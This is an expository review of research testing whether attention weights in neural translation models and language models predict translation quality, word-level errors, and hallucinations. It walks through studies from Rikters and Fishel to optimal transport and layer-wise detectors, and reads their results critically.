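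In the bad example, the source sentence is about 71 traffic accidents in Latvia, but the model's translation is about the EU and the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue". The coverage penalty was −0.90 and the two entropy penalties were −2.81 and −2.14, for a total of −5.85. In the good example, the reference is "He was a kind spirit with a big heart" and the model wrote "he was a good man with a broad heart". The penalties, in the same order, were −0.10, −1.08 and −0.85, for a total of −2.02. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.81 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 17 source tokens, and 1.08 to about three.

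Most translations are less clear-cut than these two. For a systematic test, Rikters and Fishel translated 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian with two recurrent systems, and native Latvian speakers rated the two translations of each sentence side by side. The researchers then counted how often the score preferred the same translation as the annotators, leaving out ties:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{agreements} + \text{disagreements}}$$

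| Direction | Coverage | Entropy per target token | Entropy per source token | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Latvian | 0.099 | 0.123 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Latvian to English | −0.012 | −0.200 | −0.153 | −0.153 |

A $\tau$ of 0.086 means the score agreed with the annotators in 54% of cases, and −0.153 means 42%. With at most 200 pairs, random choices would often give a $\tau$ of 0.07 in either direction, so the English-Latvian result is hard to distinguish from chance. From Latvian to English, the annotators tended to prefer the translation with the more diffuse attention.

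Rikters and Fishel suspect that the score penalizes translations that don't follow the source word by word. In their example, annotators gave a high rating to a translation about a "28-year-old old man" who "has died this week", although it scored only −3.45. Some of its subwords and function words have no clear counterpart in the source, so their attention is diffuse even though the model handled them correctly.

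The model's translation may have deserved part of its penalty, though. In the reference translation, the man is a chef, and someone found him dead in the stairwell of a local mall, but the model left all of this out. The annotators only compared two translations, so a high rating doesn't mean that this one was complete.

### How a weak score could still raise BLEU

Rikters and Fishel also put the score to work, and here the results look much better. They used it to filter data for back-translation, a technique that creates extra training data by machine-translating text from the target language into the source language. They translated about 12 million news sentences, kept the half with the best scores and trained new systems on them together with the original data. For comparison, they also kept the half that a language model found most fluent. The BLEU scores on the full test set were:

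| System trained | No synthetic data | All synthetic data | Half chosen by language model | Half chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian to English | 12.40 | 13.81 | 14.30 | 14.83 |
| English to Latvian | 11.90 | 13.50 | 13.52 | 12.76 |
| English to German | 20.11 | 22.68 | 23.48 | 23.16 |
| German to English | 26.26 | 29.35 | 29.42 | 29.47 |

The paper's headline gain of 2.22 BLEU for Latvian to English, compared with using all the synthetic data, was measured on a subset of 200 development sentences. On the full test set, the gain was 1.02 BLEU.

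A score can be poor at ranking two translations of the same sentence and still be useful for filtering out bad translations. Suppose that 10 of 100 translations are complete failures like the one about traffic accidents, that these get the ten worst scores, and that the score ranks the other 90 at random. Keeping the 50 with the best scores removes every failure. But between two ordinary translations of the same sentence, the better one gets the better score only half the time. Most of the pairs the annotators saw may have been pairs of ordinary translations.

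This doesn't explain why the correlation was negative from Latvian to English, but the direction of back-translation might make that less puzzling. Back-translation for a Latvian-English system turns English text into Latvian. In that direction the score agreed slightly with the annotators, and filtering helped the system. The English-Latvian system needs translations from Latvian into English, where the correlation was negative, and filtering lowered its BLEU by 0.74. Rikters and Fishel attribute the difference to the filter's overlap with human judgments, which they report as 60% for Latvian-English and 52% for English-Latvian. The differences in correlation and in overlap could each be due to chance, since both are based on 200 sentences per direction.

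It's also unclear how much of the gain is due to attention. Rikters and Fishel cite an earlier study in which doubling the synthetic data made the results worse, so keeping a random half might also have helped, but they didn't test this. Filtering by attention scored higher than the language-model filter by 0.53 BLEU for Latvian to English and 0.05 for German to English, but lower by 0.76 and 0.32 for the other two systems.

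A translation's usefulness as training data isn't quite the same as its quality. Fomicheva and colleagues note that one of the best measures for weighting back-translated sentences in another group's experiments predicted human ratings poorly in their own.

The second use was to choose the better of the two systems' translations for each sentence. On the 200 development sentences, the BLEU scores were:

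| Direction | Weaker system | Stronger system | Chosen by attention | Chosen by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Latvian | 13.74 | 13.80 | 14.79 | 15.12 |
| Latvian to English | 11.09 | 12.64 | 12.65 | 13.24 |
| English to German | 18.89 | 22.35 | 20.19 | 23.86 |
| German to English | 26.07 | 30.53 | 27.06 | 34.26 |

The gain of 0.99 from English to Latvian is the best of the four results. For both German directions, using the stronger system every time would have been much better. Choosing by attention was probably no better there than choosing at random, since the scores are below the midpoint between the two systems. As Rikters and Fishel point out, a badly trained system can be more confident about a bad translation than a good system is about a decent one.

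### Human ratings of Transformer translations

Fomicheva and colleagues ran a larger and more direct test in 2020. They trained Transformers for six language pairs and had at least three professional translators rate each translated Wikipedia sentence from 0 to 100. For 1,000 test sentences per pair, they compared the ratings with several measures taken from the model.

The best of these measures for Estonian-English uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and is normally used only during training. Fomicheva and colleagues left it on after training, recalculated the probability of each finished translation 30 times and averaged the results. If a translation depends on weakly learned patterns, its probability should fall when parts of the network are switched off.

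The correlations with human ratings are below. For the entropies, a positive number means that higher entropy went with lower ratings.

| Language pair | Attention entropy, average of all heads | Attention entropy, best head | Output entropy | Probability with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 0.090 | 0.241 | 0.147 | 0.259 |
| English-Chinese | 0.112 | 0.168 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Romanian-English | 0.382 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.693 |
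| Estonian-English | 0.377 | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.642 |
| Sinhala-English | 0.100 | 0.255 | 0.457 | 0.460 |
| Nepali-English | 0.205 | 0.381 | 0.528 | 0.558 |

Average attention entropy predicted quality to some extent, but it was the weakest of the four measures for every language pair. In Estonian-English it accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings (0.377 squared), compared with 41% for probability with dropout. In Sinhala-English it accounted for 1%.

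All the measures did badly for English-German, mainly because nearly all the translations were good (the average rating was 85), which left little variation to predict. The lack of variation can't explain the results for Sinhala and Nepali, where quality varied widely and output entropy did fairly well.

In Romanian-English and English-German, the attention entropy of the best single head correlated with human quality ratings more strongly than output entropy did. But Fomicheva and colleagues found this head by comparing the entropy of every head in every layer with those ratings. Someone with a new model and no ratings would not know which head to use. The choice is easier in word alignment, where Chen and colleagues could pick a layer by checking where two translation models agreed. Quality prediction has no such substitute for ratings, and Fomicheva and colleagues left the search for one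 to later work.

Someone who has ratings can also train a quality predictor on them. One such system, trained on 7,000 rated translations per language pair, did better than the best head for all six pairs, with a correlation of 0.635 for Estonian-English and 0.763 for Romanian-English. The best head's results are evidence that some attention weights carry information about quality, but it's not an obvious choice for predicting quality in practice.

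Fomicheva and colleagues argue that high entropy need not mean a bad translation, because words in different languages don't map directly onto each other. They also suspect that combining heads with different functions hides whatever information some of them have. Using the head with the lowest entropy instead of the average across heads raised the correlation with translation quality from 0.382 to 0.524 in Romanian-English but lowered it from 0.090 to zero in English-German.

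Dropout requires no assumption about how words correspond. In one example, an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika became "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." When the model translated the sentence again with dropout, one version had a "silver bullet" instead of the thread, and others mentioned a carpenter and a coffin. For a good translation, the new versions were close paraphrases of one another.

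### Comparing whole models and datasets

Two smaller studies report that lower attention entropy goes with better translation, but they mostly compare averages. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* compares three sizes of the T5 language model translating from English to German. BLEU rose with model size, from 15.8 to 18.2 to 19.6, while average attention entropy fell from 0.320 to 0.290 to 0.273. Larger models usually translate better for many reasons, so three averages can't show that sharper attention contributed to the improvement. A plot of entropy against METEOR, another automatic quality measure, showed no strong relationship.

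The same study found that lower entropy was associated with closer agreement with fast-align's word links. This follows partly from how entropy and agreement are defined. The agreement score is the average attention weight on the linked source words, and if a model spreads its attention evenly over ten words, each gets a weight of only 0.1.

*Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation for English-Tamil* (Sriharshaa, Sivanesan and Jaya Nirmala, 2026) tests NLLB and mBART on four datasets and describes a consistent relationship between low attention entropy and high translation quality. It gives no correlation coefficient, and four datasets would be too few for a reliable one.

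WikiMatrix, one of the four datasets, is an exception. Its attention entropy was high, but mBART's Tamil-to-English BLEU score was 39.7, the best result in the study. Sriharshaa and colleagues consider BLEU inflated on this dataset and cite its lower scores on chrF, which measures character overlap. Yet mBART's Tamil-to-English chrF score was also slightly higher on WikiMatrix than on the cleanest dataset (50.3 compared with 49.5).

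NLLB scored 25.3 BLEU from Tamil to English on one dataset but 0.2 on another, PMIndia, which the researchers describe as very noisy. This gap suggests that many of the reference translations belong to different sentences. In that case, even a perfect translation would score close to zero, so the PMIndia scores provide little evidence of whether attention entropy predicts quality.

### Finding individual wrong words

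A sentence-level score can't show a translator which words to check. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tests how well various measures find the words that human annotators marked as errors or that professional editors changed. The translations came from mBART, NLLB and the large language model Aya23.

Their main measure is average precision, which evaluates a ranking of all the words from most to least suspicious. It is high if the real errors are near the top, and for a random order it roughly equals the share of words that are errors.

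| Measure | mBART, six languages | Aya23, six directions | NLLB, Italian and Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Attention entropy, average of all heads | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Attention entropy, highest of all heads | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Low probability of the chosen word | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Output entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Variation in probability with dropout | 0.47 | – | 0.26 |
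| Best trained error detector | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Sarti and colleagues found attention entropy almost useless for detecting errors, but they didn't test cross-attention on its own. For mBART and NLLB, they combined the cross-attention weights on the source with the self-attention weights on the target prefix and rescaled them to sum to 1, so the entropy also depends on how attention is split between source and prefix. Aya23 has no cross-attention, so its entropy covers attention to all the preceding text. Sarti and colleagues also didn't search for the head that best predicts errors. The results are strong evidence against combining all of a model's attention into one entropy, but a well-chosen cross-attention head could still do better.

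Output probabilities aren't very good at finding errors either. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used Aya23 and Llama 3 translations into five languages, from the same translation competition as the Aya23 data above. It scored error detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are real errors with the share of real errors that are flagged. Token probability and output entropy had average F1 scores of 0.12 to 0.13, while random guessing had 0.04 to 0.06.

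One problem is that synonyms such as "begin" and "start" split the probability between them. Marashian and colleagues therefore also asked the models in a separate prompt how confident they were in each word, since the answer need not depend on the number of synonyms. This worked about as well as the output probabilities, with average F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.17, and the two kinds of confidence were only weakly related.

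### Attention-based scores for language models

Several recent methods use self-attention to detect wrong answers from language models. Few of their tests involve translation. An exception is Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. Their method ignores how widely attention is spread. It uses the weight that a head gives to the token just before the one it is generating, because in some heads this weight drops when the model makes something up. In each layer, it picks the head that gives the preceding token the most attention on average, then calculates a running confidence:

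$$c_i = \lambda\, p_i + (1 - \lambda)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $a_i$ is the head's attention to the previous token, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 for most of the models. If $p_i$ is 0.9 and the previous confidence was 0.5, an attention weight of 0.8 gives a confidence of 0.50, and a weight of 0.2 gives 0.26.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how much the average quality of the outputs rises when the most doubtful ones are discarded, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 on two translation datasets, their method scored 0.394 and 0.509, for an average of 0.452. An older score based only on attention weights got 0.176 and 0.179. The probability of the whole translation, without attention, averaged 0.397. Attention therefore seems to add something to the probabilities, but the probabilities alone give most of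 the performance. When they replaced the attention weights with gradient-based scores, the results across all tasks fell by only 0.4% on average, so the method doesn't depend on attention weights in particular.

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, uses a measure much closer to attention entropy. It is the divergence of a head's attention weights from an even spread over $T$ tokens:

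$$D = \ln T - H^{\text{att}}$$

The divergence is zero when attention is completely even and grows as attention becomes more concentrated. Van Dijk averaged the divergence over each answer for every head, then trained a probe to predict from these averages whether the answer was correct. The probe is a small classifier that assigns each head a positive or negative weight. Its AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 on question answering and math problems. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

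*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested attention entropy without a trained probe, averaging it over the heads of one layer at the last token of an answer. The answers came from the benchmarks rather than from the models. Across three models, the AUROC was 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval-QA, but only 0.58 to 0.69 on FEVER, a set of factual claims, and 0.49 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from three layers.

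HaluEval-QA is the only one of these datasets that includes a passage with the evidence. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. But the best layer on HaluEval-QA was the first, which can do little to compare an answer with the evidence. A simpler difference, such as wrong answers being longer, could also raise the entropy. Translation resembles HaluEval-QA in that the source sentence is always in the prompt, yet attention entropy was no better than chance at finding errors in Aya23's translations.

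The trained probe reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on TruthfulQA, much better than untrained entropy, though the two studies used different models and ways of answering. Training gives a probe a large advantage because it can learn, from answers already marked right or wrong, whether diffuse attention is a good or bad sign in each head. The probe's success shows that the weights contain information about correctness, but not that someone could tell whether an answer is correct from how diffuse they are.

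Van Dijk found that wrong answers were more likely than correct ones to include moments of extremely concentrated attention, the opposite of what one would expect if diffuse attention meant doubt. The probe also selected different heads for different tasks. None was selected on all four datasets, and no head position was useful in all three models. A probe for translation would probably need a separate set of rated translations for each model, as Fomicheva and colleagues' best head did.

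## Attention patterns in hallucinated translations

Most translation errors are small, so attention could be weakly related to quality on average but strongly related to the rare, severe errors. The most severe are hallucinations, translations partly or wholly unconnected to the source, like the one that turned traffic accidents in Latvia into the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue". If attention can indicate when a model fails, it should be most useful for detecting hallucinations, since the model seems to have produced them without using the source.

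### Three types of hallucination

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, sorted the hallucinations of a German-English Transformer into three types:

| Type | Meaning of the German source | The model's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | Go up to the rooms, open the windows, enjoy the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Strongly detached | In Stockholm above all, bus and subway tickets cost too much | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." |
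| Oscillatory | If the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |

A fully detached translation is unrelated to the source, while a strongly detached one keeps a little of it, such as the city in this example. An oscillatory translation wrongly repeats words or phrases. Leaving out part of the source or getting a name wrong does not count as a hallucination.

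Hallucinations are too rare to find by reading random translations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins therefore ran ten detection methods on about 1.3 million translations and had professional translators annotate 3,415 that at least one method found suspicious. The translators found 118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory hallucinations. Another 1,073 translations had less severe errors, and 2,048 were correct. The fully detached hallucinations included only 44 different sentences, so the model must have repeated some, such as praise for hotel staff.

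### Attention on the end of the sentence

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) was an early report that hallucinations produce distinctive patterns in the attention matrix. When the recurrent models in the study hallucinated, their attention stayed on a few source tokens throughout the translation.

Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, saw a similar pattern in a French-English Transformer. When the model hallucinated, its last decoder layer put nearly all its attention on the source end-of-sentence token. In one hallucination, it translated a sentence meaning "You got yourself a champion it seems!" as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!".

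The same pattern appeared when they used forced decoding on training pairs whose two sides didn't match, and they used it to clean the web-crawled part of their training data. One of their statistics was the share of source words whose total attention over the whole translation was below a threshold such as 0.2. A model trained on data filtered only by language and length still hallucinated 10 times on the test set. When they added the attention filter, the model didn't hallucinate at all, though BLEU fell from 39.6 to 38.7.

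In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) showed that mismatched training pairs can cause hallucinations. They paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones and added these pairs to the training data. The resulting model translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". When they instead paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated English ones, 76% of the model's translations of those German sentences were oscillatory.

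They also compared 100 training sentences that their model had memorized with 100 random ones. Adding a common word at the beginning made the model hallucinate on 42 of the memorized sentences but only 2 of the random ones. Attention was more concentrated for the memorized sentences, with an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.70 for the random ones. The last source token received 35% of the attention in the memorized sentences and 25% in the random ones. Sentence length could explain part of the difference in entropy, since several of the memorized examples they print are short.

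### Two simple scores

Guerreiro and colleagues tested two scores based on these observations. Both use the last decoder layer, with its heads averaged. For $I$ target tokens and $J$ source tokens, they are

$$\text{end share} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\alpha_{i,\text{end}} \qquad\qquad \text{ignored share} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{I}\alpha_{ij} < 0.2\,\right]$$

The first is the share of attention on the end-of-sentence token. The second is the share of source tokens that receive less than 0.2 total attention over the whole translation. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

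Nearly all the translations with the highest end share were correct. The ignored share was much better at detecting hallucinations. Among the methods that need no reference translation, only the model's own output probability outperformed it.

The difference makes sense if the end-of-sentence token often just receives attention that the model doesn't need elsewhere. Suppose a source with ten words and an end-of-sentence token has a 20-token translation. If the end token gets 0.70 of the attention at every step, the words share a total of 0.30 × 20 = 6. That could be 0.6 for each word, so the model may have used all of them. If the end token gets 0.95, the words share only 1, and if each gets 0.1, they all count as ignored.

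The ignored share can miss hallucinations in long translations, because total attention grows with the length of the translation. If the model produces 60 tokens and puts 0.95 of its attention on the end token each time, each source word still gets a total of 0.3 and none counts as ignored. This may be why the score is poor at finding oscillatory hallucinations. The score also flags translations that leave out part of the source, which are errors but not hallucinations.

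### The optimal transport detector

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the fixed threshold of 0.2 with a distance between attention patterns. Their detector first averages the last layer's weights over all output steps, which gives each source token's share of the attention in the whole translation:

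$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\alpha_{ij}$$

It then measures how much attention would have to move, and at what cost, to turn these shares into a reference pattern. Optimal transport finds the way of moving it that minimizes this cost.

One reference pattern gives every source token the same share, $1/J$. Here, moving attention costs the same however far it goes, and the distance becomes

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|\,\pi_j - \frac{1}{J}\,\right|$$

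Suppose three source words have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first share is 0.467 above the even share of 0.333, and each of the others is 0.233 below it. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.467, which is the amount that has to move from the first word to the others to make the shares even. With this cost function, the distance is the total variation distance, which doesn't depend on word order, so it would be the same if the second word had the 0.8.

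The other references are the attention patterns of good translations. For these, each amount of attention moved is multiplied by the number of positions it moves. If the reference were even, the total for the example would be 0.233 × 1 + 0.233 × 2 = 0.70. If the 0.8 were on the middle word, the total would be only 0.467, so this version does depend on where the attention falls.

The researchers stored, as references, the attention shares of the 250,000 translations that an automatic quality measure rated highest. For each new translation, the detector takes up to 1,000 stored translations whose lengths are within 10% of its own and averages the four smallest distances between their attention shares and those of the new translation. A translation therefore looks normal if a few good translations have a similar attention pattern. The combined detector uses the distance from even shares when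 that distance is extreme and the distance from good translations otherwise.

### Spread at one step and coverage of the whole source

Averaging over steps changes what the weights measure. Here are three ways to attend to a three-word source while writing three words:

| Attention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average entropy per step | Distance of the average from even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
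| One word after another | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the last word | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Always all three | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | 0 |

The first pattern is typical of a good word-for-word translation, and the second is what a hallucination might look like. Attention entropy can't distinguish between them. Coverage, which is how the combined attention from all steps is distributed over the source, can distinguish the first pattern from the second but not from the third.

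The two quantities are connected by an exact formula:

$$H(\pi) = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} H^{\text{att}}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_{ij}\ln\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\pi_j}$$

The entropy of the average attention shares equals the average entropy per step plus a non-negative term that measures how much the attention moves between steps. If nearly all the attention in a translation goes to one or two source tokens, the average entropy per step must therefore also be low.

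If low attention entropy means that the model is confident, a hallucination with all its attention on one token would count as one of its most confident translations. This is a serious problem for using entropy to measure uncertainty, because other evidence suggests that the model is not confident when it hallucinates. In Guerreiro and colleagues' data, hallucinations tended to have low output probabilities, and translating the same sentences again with dropout gave widely varying results. For most hallucinations, at least one of ten such attempts was correct.

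Low entropy does not reliably indicate a hallucination either. A good word-for-word translation also has low entropy, and a recurrent model's hallucinated translation about the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue" had very diffuse attention. Rikters and Fishel's coverage penalty resembles the optimal transport detector more than their entropy penalties do.

### How well the detectors work for each type

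The table gives the AUROC of several detectors on the annotated translations, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Based on attention* | | | | |
| Ignored share | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Distance from even shares | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Distance from good translations | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
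| Combined detector | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| *Not based on attention weights alone* | | | | |
| Output probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ALTI+ source share | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| CometKiwi | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

CometKiwi predicts translation quality and was trained on more than a million human ratings. LaBSE turns the source and the translation into vectors, and the score is the similarity between the two vectors.

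Fully detached hallucinations are easy to detect with almost any method. The optimal transport distance between the attention distribution and a uniform one detects them hardly better than the share of source words that attention mostly ignores. Both are about as good as the output probability, which the model computes anyway.

The clearest gain is for oscillatory hallucinations, but it may not come entirely from attention. An oscillating translation is often too long for its source, and the detector compares it with good translations of the same length, which usually have longer sources. Guerreiro and colleagues say that the length filter penalizes such mismatches and is particularly useful for this type. Without it, the AUROC for all hallucinations fell from 0.84 to 0.81. They don't report how well the length ratio performs alone.

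The comparison also favors the newer methods, the optimal transport detector and LaBSE, because they weren't used to choose the translations for annotation. The ignored share and the output probability were among the methods used, so the dataset contains many of their false alarms.

Even the combined detector is far from reliable. To catch 90% of the hallucinations (about 265), it would also flag 48% of the other translations (nearly 1,500), compared with 27% for LaBSE. These translations are unusually suspicious, so the false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary text, but hallucinations are also much rarer there.

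### Differences between decoder layers

The optimal transport detector uses only the last decoder layer. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) examines all six layers of the same model, from L0 at the bottom to L5 at the top, on 3,414 of the annotated translations.

The concentration score measures how unevenly attention is distributed at each step, averaged over all steps. It does not measure coverage of the source sentence. Hallucinations had more concentrated attention than other translations (0.296 compared with 0.249), which contradicts a passage in the paper that describes low scores as the warning sign.

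Attention also moved less from one step to the next, with an average shift of 0.082 in hallucinations and 0.124 in the other translations. Normally, attention moves a lot in the first quarter of a translation and then settles. In hallucinations, this early movement was missing from the first step. The researchers suggest that a detector could flag a hallucination before the translation is finished, but they didn't test one.

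The "confirmed-correct" comparison group has 2,882 translations, but the original annotators judged only 2,048 to be correct, so more than 800 must contain less severe errors.

How well the scores detected each type, again as AUROC, was:

| Type | Concentration, best layer | Concentration, L5 | Same top token at every step | Distance from good translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
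| Strongly detached | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Oscillatory | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

The last two columns combine all the layers. Concentration detected fully detached hallucinations well in L1 to L4, with an AUROC above 0.93 in each, but was close to chance in L0. In L5 it was misleading for the other two types, because these hallucinations tended to have less concentrated attention than other translations. Onyshchuk and colleagues point out that attention in L5 is highly concentrated whether or not the translation is good. This explains why concentration in L5 is a poor signal, but not why it tended to be lower for these two types of hallucination.

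In L5, the earlier detector found fully detached hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.96, but measuring each step separately gives only 0.75. This suggests that coverage is the better clue, although the two scores also use different transport costs. The "same top token" score supports this. It measures how consistently one source token has the highest weight throughout the translation, and it was the best single score for fully detached hallucinations. In these translations, the same source token had the highest weight at nearly every step, whatever word the model was writing.

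### Attention compared with source contributions

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared attention with layerwise relevance propagation, the method Voita and colleagues used to measure how much the source and the prefix each contribute to a prediction. They made an English-Chinese Transformer hallucinate by misspelling or capitalizing words in the input, or by adding a token at its start. After a few misspellings, for example, the model translated a passage about Republicans Abroad as a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to delete comments.

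They then compared each hallucination with the model's translation of the unaltered source. The numbers are differences in units of standard deviation, and a positive number means a higher value for hallucinations:

| Type of hallucination | Method | Share of source tokens that contribute strongly | Similarity of contributions from step to step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | Attention | −1.03 | +1.92 |
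| Repetitive | Relevance propagation | −1.05 | +3.16 |
| Fluent | Attention | +0.51 | −1.10 |
| Fluent | Relevance propagation | −1.13 | +2.16 |

According to relevance propagation, repetitive and fluent hallucinations both rely on a few source tokens, which stay the same throughout the translation. Attention weights show the same pattern for repetitive hallucinations but the opposite pattern for fluent ones, which are more likely to mislead readers. The result for fluent hallucinations also conflicts with the German-English model, where attention is concentrated and static in fully detached hallucinations. An attention pattern that signals hallucination in one model may therefore not do so in another.

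The end-of-sentence token was no better as a warning sign here, since it made up 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in normal translations.

Xu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on these features and tested them on hallucinations that occurred with unaltered input. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.91 for German-English and 0.97 for English-Chinese with relevance propagation, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 with attention weights. Output probability did no better than chance, at 0.38 and 0.50, although it had done well on the other dataset. The test sentences came from unfamiliar kinds of text, where faithful translations with rare words could have low probabilities and hallucinations made of common words could have high ones.

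In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) applied ALTI+, which traces each prediction back to the source and the prefix, to the German-English dataset. A low average source share was a strong sign of a fully detached hallucination. At a threshold that caught 90% of these, 67% of the flagged translations were fully detached, compared with 31% for output probability and 70% for LaBSE. For all types of hallucination together, ALTI+ reached only 12.5% by the same measure, slightly above the 9.5% that flagging every translation would give. Dale and colleagues suggest that ALTI+ works best when most of the words are hallucinated because it averages over the whole translation.

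Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the source share was slightly higher in hallucinations, by about 0.1. The studies used different models, languages and ways of obtaining hallucinations, but their different measures may also help explain the conflicting results. Relevance propagation, unlike ALTI+, can attribute influence to an idle token, so a hallucination that depends on such a token could have a high source share under relevance propagation and a low one under ALTI+.

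### Hallucinations that attention does not reveal

The combined detector missed some hallucinations that were exact copies of the German source. To copy a sentence, the model attends to one word after another, so its attention looks like that of a good translation. A program can easily find these copies by comparing the output with the source.

Mild repetition is harder to detect. For example, the detector missed "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design", where one repeated word hardly changes the average attention. More than 90% of the oscillatory hallucinations it missed were so mild that a simple check for repeated phrases missed them too. The detector also missed strongly detached translations in which only a small part was unrelated to the source.

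Errors may also start in the encoder, before the decoder attends to anything. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) found that hallucinations often occur alongside a deficient encoder, especially deficient word embeddings, and vulnerable cross-attention. They also found that cross-attention reduced some of the errors that the encoder caused. If the encoder state for a rare word is poor, the decoder can attend to the right position and still get the wrong information.

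Attention scores may miss errors in summaries because a model can attend to the right passage and then misstate what it says. Onyshchuk and colleagues tested their attention scores on 1,116 summaries of news articles, some of them unfaithful to the article. The scores had a balanced accuracy of about 57%, where guessing gives 50%, even though the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. A detector trained for the task reached 72%. When the researchers trained a classifier on the attention scores from one set of summaries and applied it to another, its balanced accuracy was 44%.
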